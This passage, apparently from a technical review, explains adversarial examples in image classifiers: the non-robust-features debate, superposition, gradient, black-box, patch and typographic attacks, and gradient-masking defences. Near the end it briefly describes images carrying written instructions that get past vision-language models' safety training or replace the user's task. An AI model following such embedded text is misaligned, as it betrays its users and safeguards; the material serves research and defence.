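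Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on his perturbations scored 2.5% on unaltered images with their correct labels, and gave the shifted label to 75.9% of them. It had learned from the visible features and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues later confirmed that a new network learns almost nothing from such non-transferring examples, with accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for shifted ones. When they used ordinary attacks instead, the accuracies were 62.0% and 33.4%.

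Nakkiran's results for ordinary attacks also qualify a claim by Engstrom and colleagues. They had argued that networks can learn more from non-robust features than from robust ones, because 43.7% of their network's answers matched the correct labels and only 16.2% matched the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's L∞ experiment, 23.7% matched the correct labels and 40.4% the shifted ones. Robust features pointing to the wrong labels could not explain nearly as much as 23.7%, so the network still learned something useful from non-robust features, but it no longer learned more from them than from robust ones.

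Nakkiran's second argument uses a classification problem that, by any reasonable definition, has no non-robust features. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1. A simple classifier that averages the pixels can withstand any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images, 10% of them mislabeled, until it matched 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image.

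The network became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels. A white image labelled "black" sits among many white images labelled "white", so the network's output has to change sharply over short distances to fit them all. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

Mislabelled images also occur in real datasets. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several in standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs. They showed that label noise contributes to vulnerability, but that removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust.

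Nakkiran's third objection was that the definition itself is empty, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For example, someone could change a reliable ear detector's output only on slightly perturbed pictures that never occur naturally. The new function would be just as useful because it matches the old one on all natural images, but an attacker could reverse its output with a small perturbation. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) raised the related problem that a feature can meet the definition by combining a useful robust part with a fragile part that predicts nothing.

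Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition permits such mixtures, but replied that the experiment with shifted labels rules them out as an explanation. An attack on a mixed feature would reverse only its useless part. The robust part would still match the original class, so a new network would learn to link it with the wrong label and fail on real photographs. Since their network succeeded, the perturbations must have contained something that predicts the class.

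They also said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting faults such as overfitting would not eliminate the problem. They pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their explanation of transfer. The reply is fair, and the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. An attacker can exploit either kind of weakness, so a defence must address both.

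### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary attacks use each kind of weakness. For every successful attack on a network, they showed the original and altered images to four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then divided the change in the four networks' average output by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also treat the image as having changed class, while a value near 0 means the attack used a blind spot of one particular network.

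On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks with an L∞ budget of 3/255 scored below 0.10 on this measure. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore often rely on blind spots, while larger ones almost always change features that several networks share. Because the measure uses transfer to identify shared features, it cannot independently prove that those features cause transfer.

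A separate check by Crawford and colleagues supports the distinction. They applied random crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time, which suggests they depend on a precise arrangement of pixels.

The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, made blind spots rarer. But attackers still needed an average L2 perturbation of only 0.38 to change the shared features, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

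### Whether the patterns are useful for anything else

In the relabelling experiment, both networks learned by matching images to labels. Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels, using three methods: recognising two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks on datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then added a linear classifier to see how well the networks' representations separated the classes.

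With robust features, ordinary labelled training and each of the three methods reached at least 79% of the accuracy they achieved on the original CIFAR-10 images. With non-robust features, the lowest share was 31%, although these features worked well in labelled training. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the networks had the same architecture.

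Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and are not "real" features. Their results do limit the explanation of transfer, because networks reliably learn the same faint patterns only when they share a training method as well as data. Whether the features are "real" depends on the definition. Ilyas and colleagues require only that a feature predict the label on natural images, and poor results in filling in hidden patches don't contradict that. Training without the label "airliner" is less likely to pick out a faint pattern that mainly helps predict that label.

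Faint patterns can also stop being useful when the images change. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, the network trained on mislabelled images reached 59.2% balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, against 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays it reached 81.6%, against 50%. They chose their target classes at random, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage of visible features that Goh described.

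Mouton and colleagues' comparison with adversarial training does not depend on relabelling. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, accuracy fell to 24.9% for the ordinary network and 45.8% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks also did better on degraded images in three of the other four datasets, with chest X-rays the exception. The degradations were artificial, and the researchers did not train the ordinary networks to cope with them. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

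## Why features that rarely occur together interfere inside a network

Gorton and Lewis's explanation of adversarial examples starts from how networks store features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier that computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of only 512 numbers. If every feature needed its own number, that layer could not hold even one feature per class. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how small networks store more features than a layer has numbers. These networks make errors on some inputs in which several features occur together.

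In their account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's values. The layer holds the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength, and the network reads a feature by measuring how far this sum extends along its direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but some of their directions then overlap. The overlap lets one feature cause a false reading of another, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when few features are active at once, because inactive features have a strength of 0 and add nothing to the sum.

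Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features x into a smaller hidden layer h and recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In one demonstration, the networks had five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks stored two of them at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

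### Five features in a plane

Five vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, can represent five features. When one feature is active at full strength, its two neighbours each get a reading of cos 72° = 0.309, and the two features further away each get cos 144° = −0.809. An offset of −0.309 cancels the neighbours' readings, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The active feature's output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, and the other four outputs are zero. In the trained networks, the vectors were slightly longer than 1, which partly made up for the offset.

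Suppose both neighbours of an absent feature are active. They contribute 0.309 each, or 0.618 together, and subtracting the offset leaves 0.309. The output therefore shows the absent feature at about 45% of the strength of a real one. It shows neither of the active features, because the signal for each is only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which is below the threshold. A better way of reading the hidden layer would not help, because the two active features together produce exactly the same point there as the absent feature would alone at a strength of 0.618.

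When two features next to each other in the pentagon are active together, both correctly come out as exactly 1. This is true of five of the ten possible pairs. Each of the other five looks like a single feature that is absent from the input. In one set of experiments with pentagons, each feature was active 5% of the time, so two or more were active in only about 2.3% of inputs, and one of the five harmful pairs occurred alone in about 1%. Errors this rare add little to the training loss, but an attacker can choose a harmful pair every time.

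### Incompatible features in opposite directions

Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals, tended to end up at right angles, where they do not interfere, while those that never did tended to end up in opposite directions. This uses the space efficiently, since two overlapping features do not interfere on natural inputs if they are never both active.

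Two opposite features share one dimension, and the hidden layer stores only the difference between them. If both are fully active, the difference is 0, the same as if neither were present. Suppose a real classifier stored fur and fuselage this way. As an attacker raised the fuselage signal on a picture of a pig from 0 to 1, the fur reading would fall from 1 to 0. The fuselage detector would respond only once the signal passed 1, when the fur reading was already 0, so the network could never detect both at once.

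This casts some doubt on Armstrong's guess that the altered pig would still register as having fur. The detectors' outputs would match a natural combination of features, even though the input contained an unnatural one. However, Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which properties of such small networks carry over to real ones.

### Vulnerability in toy models

In a toy network without superposition, the reading of the first feature weights the inputs by (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, c, −c, c, …), where c is a small overlap. An attacker can therefore change the first reading by nudging all the other inputs in the right directions. Under an L∞ budget, with 100 overlaps of 0.1, these nudges together have ten times the effect of changing the first input alone. Under an L2 budget, spreading the change over all the inputs increases the effect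 by only about 41%.

Elhage and colleagues used L2 attacks a tenth the size of the average input. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are compelling explanations that do not involve it.

A critic in a forum discussion objected that the result was only a correlation, since a network that learns more features may be easier to fool because the attacker has more features to use. The critic also distrusted the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. In many classifiers, scaling up the weights would raise this number without changing any label. Another participant replied that the toy networks use the same weights to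 store and recover features, so the scale of the weights matters there. Elhage and colleagues also had a second measure that does not depend on scale and broadly agrees with the first.

If narrow layers increase superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, deep narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. The critic's main objection was that Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. One reply was that two networks with the same features and number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. The critic answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one to hold as much about the picture. That is true, but a deep network can spread its features over many layers, so its narrow layers may not need to hold as much. Depth also changes much else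 about a network, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the claim that superposition causes vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis went beyond correlation by intervening in toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data ranging from dense to sparse. Sparser data led to more superposition and more vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. They then used adversarial training, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was twice as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

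Neither intervention fully isolates superposition, because the first also changes the data and the second may change other properties of the network. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the features overlap matters as well as how much.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarial training removes. The data contained 30 features with values up to 6, representing robust features, and 70 with values up to 0.2, representing non-robust ones. Ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels tested, while adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small ones at every level. This result is only loosely linked to non-robust features, because a feature 30 times smaller contributes about 900 times less to the squared error,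 so almost any pressure to store fewer features would remove the small ones first.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues write, in nearly the same terms as Armstrong, that an adversary can "activate features in combinations natural data never produces". They tested this on an artificial task in which every input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network had to pass this evidence through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because they could recalculate the correct class after any change to the input, they could tell whether the change had fooled the network or had really changed the class.

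For an attack from class a to class b, the best change to input i under an L2 budget is proportional to

vᵢ · (w_b − w_a),

where vᵢ is the direction in which that input moves the hidden layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Suppose class 1 points east and class 2 north. If class 3 points north-east, it overlaps equally with both, and an attack from 1 to 2 leaves its evidence alone. If class 3 points south-east, the attack lowers its evidence, although that evidence has no bearing on whether class 1 or class 2 has the larger total.

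Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the direction the formula predicted. Their cosine similarity to that direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and a random direction scores about 0. But the formula gives the best attack direction for any linear network of this kind, whether or not its features overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

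Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change to the input that altered the network's answer also changed the correct answer. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 as more classes share each dimension.

| Size of hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
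|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Any extra difficulty from having more classes does not explain the pattern, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

The arrangement of the classes also affected how often attacks transferred. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Linking the classes in pairs, so that the two classes in each pair tended to be active together, raised this to 33%. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. This is one way shared training data could produce shared weaknesses.

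### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, classifiers that process an image as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the class scores and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten.

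Widening this layer from two dimensions to ten did not make the network much harder to fool, which suggests that overlaps in the layer were not the main cause of vulnerability. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy rose from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Among images the networks had classified correctly, the attack therefore fooled about 80% with the narrow layer and 85% with the wide one.

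Stevinson and colleagues take the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. It is equally good evidence that crowding in the last layer is not the main cause. Attacks succeed about as often without the overlaps in that layer, although those overlaps determine much of an attack's side effects. This is compatible with the researchers' claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, since they do not claim that it is necessary. Features could also overlap in earlier layers.

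Gorton and Lewis also looked at earlier layers, using versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each set of activations from a few of them. With the same number of directions per image, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition.

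In the last of the network's four stages, clean images activated an average of 126 dictionary features, images altered by a single-step gradient attack activated 128, and images altered by a many-step attack activated 351. The increase under the many-step attack fits the idea that attacks combine many features that do not normally occur together. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations might need more directions to rebuild any unfamiliar pattern, whatever its cause.

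Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference. On simple tasks with plenty of capacity, adversarial training could increase this number while making the network more robust. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number fell. The pattern held for three types of network, including ResNet-18. This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, in which more superposition always means more vulnerability, but some arrangements of overlapping features may still be safer than others.

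The decisive experiment on large classifiers is still missing. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether the network's robustness changed. Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition only near the output, where the features are known classes. They leave the middle layers and the largest models to future work, although they expect superposition to persist there because larger models seem to represent more features. None of these experiments located a pair of features such as fur and fuselage in a large classifier to see whether they point in opposite directions, or whether an attack that raises one feature's activation lowers the other's.

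## How attackers build adversarial examples

An attacker who wants Inception-v3 to label the pig "airliner" must choose a change for each of 268,203 values. With white-box access, the attacker can compute these changes from the gradient. Other attackers make visible changes, adding a printed patch, a real object or a written word to which the network gives too much weight.

### Following the gradient

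An attacker can fix the budget and search within it for the perturbation that makes the loss for "airliner" as small as possible. Alternatively, the attacker can insist on the label and search for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimise size(δ), subject to label(x + δ) = airliner and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image.

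The fast gradient sign method works within a fixed budget and takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from their linear argument. In the targeted version, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out, the attacker computes

x′ = x − ε × sign(gradient of loss(θ, x, airliner)).

The gradient has one entry for each value in the image, and the sign function keeps only whether that entry is positive or negative. The attacker then brightens or darkens each value by 0.005, whichever would lower the loss for "airliner". The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

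When an attacker doesn't need a particular wrong answer, one step is often enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits and raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Reaching a chosen class is much harder, because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting image. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the airliner logit until the pixel has moved by 0.002, then lowers it at the same rate. A single step of 0.005 overshoots the peak by 0.003 and leaves the logit lower than it started. Steps of 0.001 would reach the peak and stay near it.

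Projected gradient descent takes many small steps. At each one, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every value by a small amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and then projects the result back into the budget. For an L∞ budget, projecting means resetting any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it. With a budget of ε = 0.005 and a step size of α = 0.002, a pixel that starts at 0.400 would reach 0.406 after three brightening steps, so the projection resets it to 0.405.

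Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started this search from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as randomly chosen points. So an image like the pig probably has a great many different adversarial versions within a small budget, all about equally damaging. As the budget grew, the perturbations lined up less well with the gradient at the original image, which is another reason a single step is not enough.

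Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. Their evidence was experimental, and they did not rule out rare perturbations that cause a much higher loss.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. A gradient method cannot handle the condition "the label is airliner" directly, because the label stays the same until it suddenly flips. They replaced the condition with a penalty that falls smoothly:

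minimise size(δ) + c × f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest other logit − airliner logit, −κ).

If the pig's logit leads the airliner's by 2.3, the penalty f is 2.3. It falls to 0 when the two logits are equal, and with κ = 0 it can go no lower. With κ = 4.6, the attack continues until the airliner's logit leads every other class's by 4.6, which means odds of about 99 to one against the runner-up. Attackers use a larger κ when they want an example that is likely to transfer.

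The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target label over keeping the perturbation small. If c is too low, the image barely changes, and if it is too high, the search changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that worked. They also wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w, so every step produced a valid image.

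Using logits instead of probabilities in one objective raised its success rate from 44% to 100% on handwritten digits with random target classes. Far from the target, the probability of "airliner" is close to 0 and barely changes as the image changes. For one of the probability-based objectives, the average gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. The target logit rose almost in a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, which gives some support to the linear account, even though the path crosses many linear pieces.

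Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on 1,000 photographs that Inception-v3, the network in the pig example, had classified correctly. They let each attack use as large a budget as it needed. The table gives the success rates, with the average L∞ size of the successful perturbations in brackets.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
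| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.010) | 98% (0.030) |
| Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.010) |

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a budget of 0.006 on average for a random target, close to the pig's 0.005, so the pig is a fairly typical case. Their separate attack that limits how many pixels change had to alter an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels. None of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

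Attackers have also started from a black image and made a network classify it as each of the ten digits, though none of the resulting images contained a recognisable digit. The attack does not need a conflicting object in the picture, and any change in the network's detection of features such as fur or wings is a side effect.

### Attacks without access to the gradient

An attacker who can query a model but not inspect it can build a substitute. As OpenAI describes the method, the attacker sends chosen inputs to the target model, records the labels it returns and trains a second model to reproduce them. The attacker has full access to this second model and can easily compute a perturbation that fools it. The attacker then relies on the perturbation transferring, which means that it also fools the original model.

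Other black-box attacks query the target throughout the search. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, then lower it, and calculate the slope from the difference in the outputs. Doing this for every value in the pig photograph would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Practical versions use fewer queries by estimating only some of the slopes at each step or by changing many pixels together.

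If the model returns only a label, small changes to the picture usually reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. The attacker can instead start with a picture that the model already labels "airliner" and move it gradually towards the pig, keeping only the steps that leave the label unchanged. Wiyatno and colleagues list this method as the Boundary Attack, and the method that uses the model's scores as Zeroth Order Optimization. Both need more queries than a white-box attack, and the owner of a service can limit or monitor queries. An attacker with a substitute model can refine the perturbation offline, which avoids much of that exposure.

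### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences appear to work only because they deprive the attacker of a useful gradient, which is called gradient masking. OpenAI illustrates it with a model that reports only its most likely class instead of probabilities. A tiny change to the image then almost never changes the output, so the attacker cannot tell which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before, and the attacker can often find one by computing a perturbation on a substitute model.

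Defensive distillation shows how masking can happen by accident. Its designers trained one network, then trained a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training they divided the logits by a temperature, such as 100, before the softmax, and they removed the division afterwards. Initial tests suggested that the method cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

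Carlini and Wagner found that the second network had compensated for the division by producing much larger logits. The sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on average. Suppose the pig's logit leads the airliner's by 2.3 after division by 100. Without the division, the lead is 230, and the probability of "airliner" is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The usual 32-bit number format rounds both this probability and the gradient to 0, so the older attacks stopped at the first step.

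Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses the logits, so the rounding did not affect it. The attack succeeded on every image under all three norms they tested. The defence did increase the average L2 perturbation for random targets, from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but this is a small gain compared with the near-immunity that the first tests suggested. An older method also worked again once the attacker divided the logits by T. The single-step attack still failed after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

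Adversarial training can also mask gradients if it uses a weak attack. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes work in which networks trained on single-step examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. This suggests masked gradients, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and so should never do worse. Goodfellow and colleagues' early results are weak evidence of the same problem. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of single-step examples built against itself and 19.6% of those built against an ordinary network.

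Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish several ways a gradient can become useless. It may vanish or explode, an operation such as rounding may have no useful derivative, or randomness inside the defence may change the gradient each time it is measured. Attackers have developed a response to each. They can calculate the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the rounding, and they can average out randomness over many runs. Wiyatno and colleagues cite seven defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that other researchers circumvented shortly after the acceptance decisions, because the defences relied on masking gradients.

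OpenAI wrote in 2017 that every defence strategy it had tested failed because it blocked one kind of attack and left another open. Such failures are why researchers now expect defences to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. If a defence rejected pictures in which fur and fuselage occur together, for example, the attacker would add that check to the objective and search for a perturbation that passes it. High robust accuracy against an attacker who ignores the check would be weak evidence that the defence works.

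Designing such an attack takes skill, and defenders have little incentive to break their own work. AutoAttack, which Li and colleagues used to test Ilyas and colleagues' filtered dataset, gives every defense the same minimum test. It runs four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune: two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest perturbation, and a query attack that needs no gradient. One of the gradient descent attacks uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its logits by 100. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

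AutoAttack's query attack can expose gradient masking that defeats its other three attacks. But AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, so it cannot replace an attack designed for a particular defence. A defence with an unusual component, such as a separate check on whether features agree, still needs its own attack.

### Patches that work on any picture

A perturbation like the one on the pig is computed for one photograph, whereas an adversarial patch is a visible sticker that an attacker can place in many scenes. KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) describes a demonstration in which a network correctly labelled a banana. Adding a sticker with an ordinary picture of a toaster did not change the label, but a specially computed patch changed it to "toaster".

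To make a patch, the attacker drops the limit on how much each pixel may change and limits the area instead. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, write the search roughly as

minimise the average of loss(θ, picture with patch, target class) + penalty(patch),

where the average covers many source pictures, positions and distortions such as blur, rotation and changes of colour. Since the attacker cannot choose the picture, the patch must contain something that signals the target class almost everywhere. An airliner patch built this way would work on pigs, bananas and furniture alike.

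Patches made from real photographs of the target class are much weaker than computed patches. Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches that covered one sixteenth of the picture. When they used shrunken photographs of the target class, the network gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024. Crops from the middle of such photographs averaged 0.0018. Adding one real object of the wrong class is therefore usually not enough to create an adversarial example. A computed patch works because it presents the class's features in a stronger form than a photograph does.

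Most computed patches look like abstract patterns. Casper and colleagues wanted patches that people could describe, so they used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, and adjusted the numbers in its inner layers instead of the pixels. Changing these numbers alters whole shapes and textures. They also added penalties for patches that looked unrealistic, did not clearly resemble any one class, or resembled the target class. The resulting patch should look like one thing to a person while pushing the classifier under attack towards another.

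They compared seven versions of the method. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the network did not assign to the target class when shown the patch alone, and they tested every patch on 100 pictures. The patches optimised pixel by pixel, without the generator or the extra penalties, were the least effective. But all seven versions also penalised fine-grained patterns, which may have handicapped the pixel-level patches most.

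The disguises were not perfect. One patch aimed at the class "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the network also classified it as a crane at full size. But Casper and colleagues noticed that the crane had a pufferfish's colouring and patterning. They suggest that shrinking the patch hid the finer, crane-like details and left the pufferfish-like ones more prominent. This patch is an unnatural combination in Armstrong's sense, since it joins a bird's outline to a fish's skin, but here a person can see both parts.

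To test the patches in the physical world, the researchers made 100 more, printed the ten with the highest target confidence and photographed each beside nine objects, including a backpack, a lemon and a pair of jeans. The network classified every object correctly without a patch, but when a patch was present it gave the target class an average probability of 0.312, more than half of what the same patches had achieved digitally. The standard deviation was 0.318, so some patches worked very well and others hardly at all. As these were the best ten of 100, an average patch would probably do worse.

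### Real objects in the wrong scene

Casper and colleagues used their patches to find natural objects that fool a network. They first generated patches that made the ResNet-50 classify pictures of bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. When the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". A similar search suggested that blue objects would make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one.

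The traffic light appears to matter mainly when a bee is already present, and it does not seem to work by resembling a fly. When Casper and colleagues generated images that activated the "fly" output as strongly as possible, they found little sign of traffic lights in them. The network could produce this effect by simply adding up evidence, without any special detector for the combination. Bees and flies share many features, so a picture of a bee probably already has a high "fly" score, and the coloured circles could raise it enough to make "fly" the top label, whereas the same small increase would not change the label of a picture of a sofa.

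This is close to Armstrong's idea, but unlike the altered pig, the bee picture really does contain both a bee and a traffic light. A network could detect both correctly and still output the wrong label, and a check for false features would not flag the picture. A bee can land on a traffic light, but photographs of this are rare.

The experiment shows that such combinations exist but not how common they are. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects. They then displayed the six pictures, out of 50, on which the pasted object had raised the target's confidence most. They describe this part as a proof of concept. A person also had to look at the patches and think of a matching object. The whole project needed a modest amount of computing, less than 400 hours, mostly on an older type of graphics processor.

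Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, also rely on visible features, but Geirhos and colleagues chose the two features without using information from the network. Casper and colleagues used the network's gradients to find an object that would mislead it.

### Written labels

An attacker may not need to compute anything if the model can read text in images. Because CLIP matches pictures with text, someone can mislead it by writing the wrong word on an object. For the pig, this would mean hanging a sign that says "airliner" around its neck. According to *QuISE* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that misleading labels could override the rest of a picture when CLIP classified it. Materzyńska and colleagues later traced this to CLIP's image encoder, which mixes its representations of written words with those of the things they name. *Dyslexify* (2025) also attributes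 the weakness to CLIP's reliance on text during training.

A pig and a sign can naturally occur together. A person who reads the sign and sees the pig understands that only the pig answers the question "What animal is this?", but the model mistakenly treats the word as evidence about the object. Its text detector is correct, just as the traffic light detector may be.

The largest test with real photographs is SCAM, a benchmark from 2025. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) summarises the results: across 99 vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, written labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. Words added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones. On average, then, the models still classified most pictures correctly, and a written label is far less reliable than a computed perturbation.

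Papers from 2026 still treat the problem as open. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still biases CLIP's representation of a picture. This affects many newer systems because large vision-language models often use CLIP as their image encoder. The researchers identified parts of the encoder that respond disproportionately to text. Intervening on those parts, without further training, substantially improved object classification under attack and helped several recent vision-language models answer questions about pictures. These improvements show that those models still followed written labels to some extent, though not how much the strongest commercial systems of 2026 do.

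Attackers have also improved the labels. *QuISE* describes a method in which a vision-language model writes misleading text that suits the picture. In SceneTAP, a language model plans both the wording and a place in the scene where it will look natural. *Not What You Asked For* reports that SceneTAP misled state-of-the-art models even in physical settings, and also applies the attack to household robots, using printed stickers.

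Text in a picture can also act as an instruction. *QuISE* cites attacks that put a harmful request in an image to get past safety training that covers only typed text, and others that use the image to replace the user's task. These attacks exploit a different weakness than the false label does, because the model follows the text instead of misidentifying an object.

### What a camera preserves

Even saving the altered pig as an ordinary image file can damage the perturbation, because the format rounds each pixel value to a whole brightness step. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images and, when this spoiled the attack, repaired them by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Printing, lighting and camera focus cause much larger errors, which the attacker cannot correct afterwards.

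Some computed perturbations still work, but Casper and colleagues judge that early attacks of this kind had only limited success, and only in controlled conditions.

To improve the odds, an attacker can simulate the camera during the search and minimise

the average over distortions t of loss(θ, t(x + δ), airliner),

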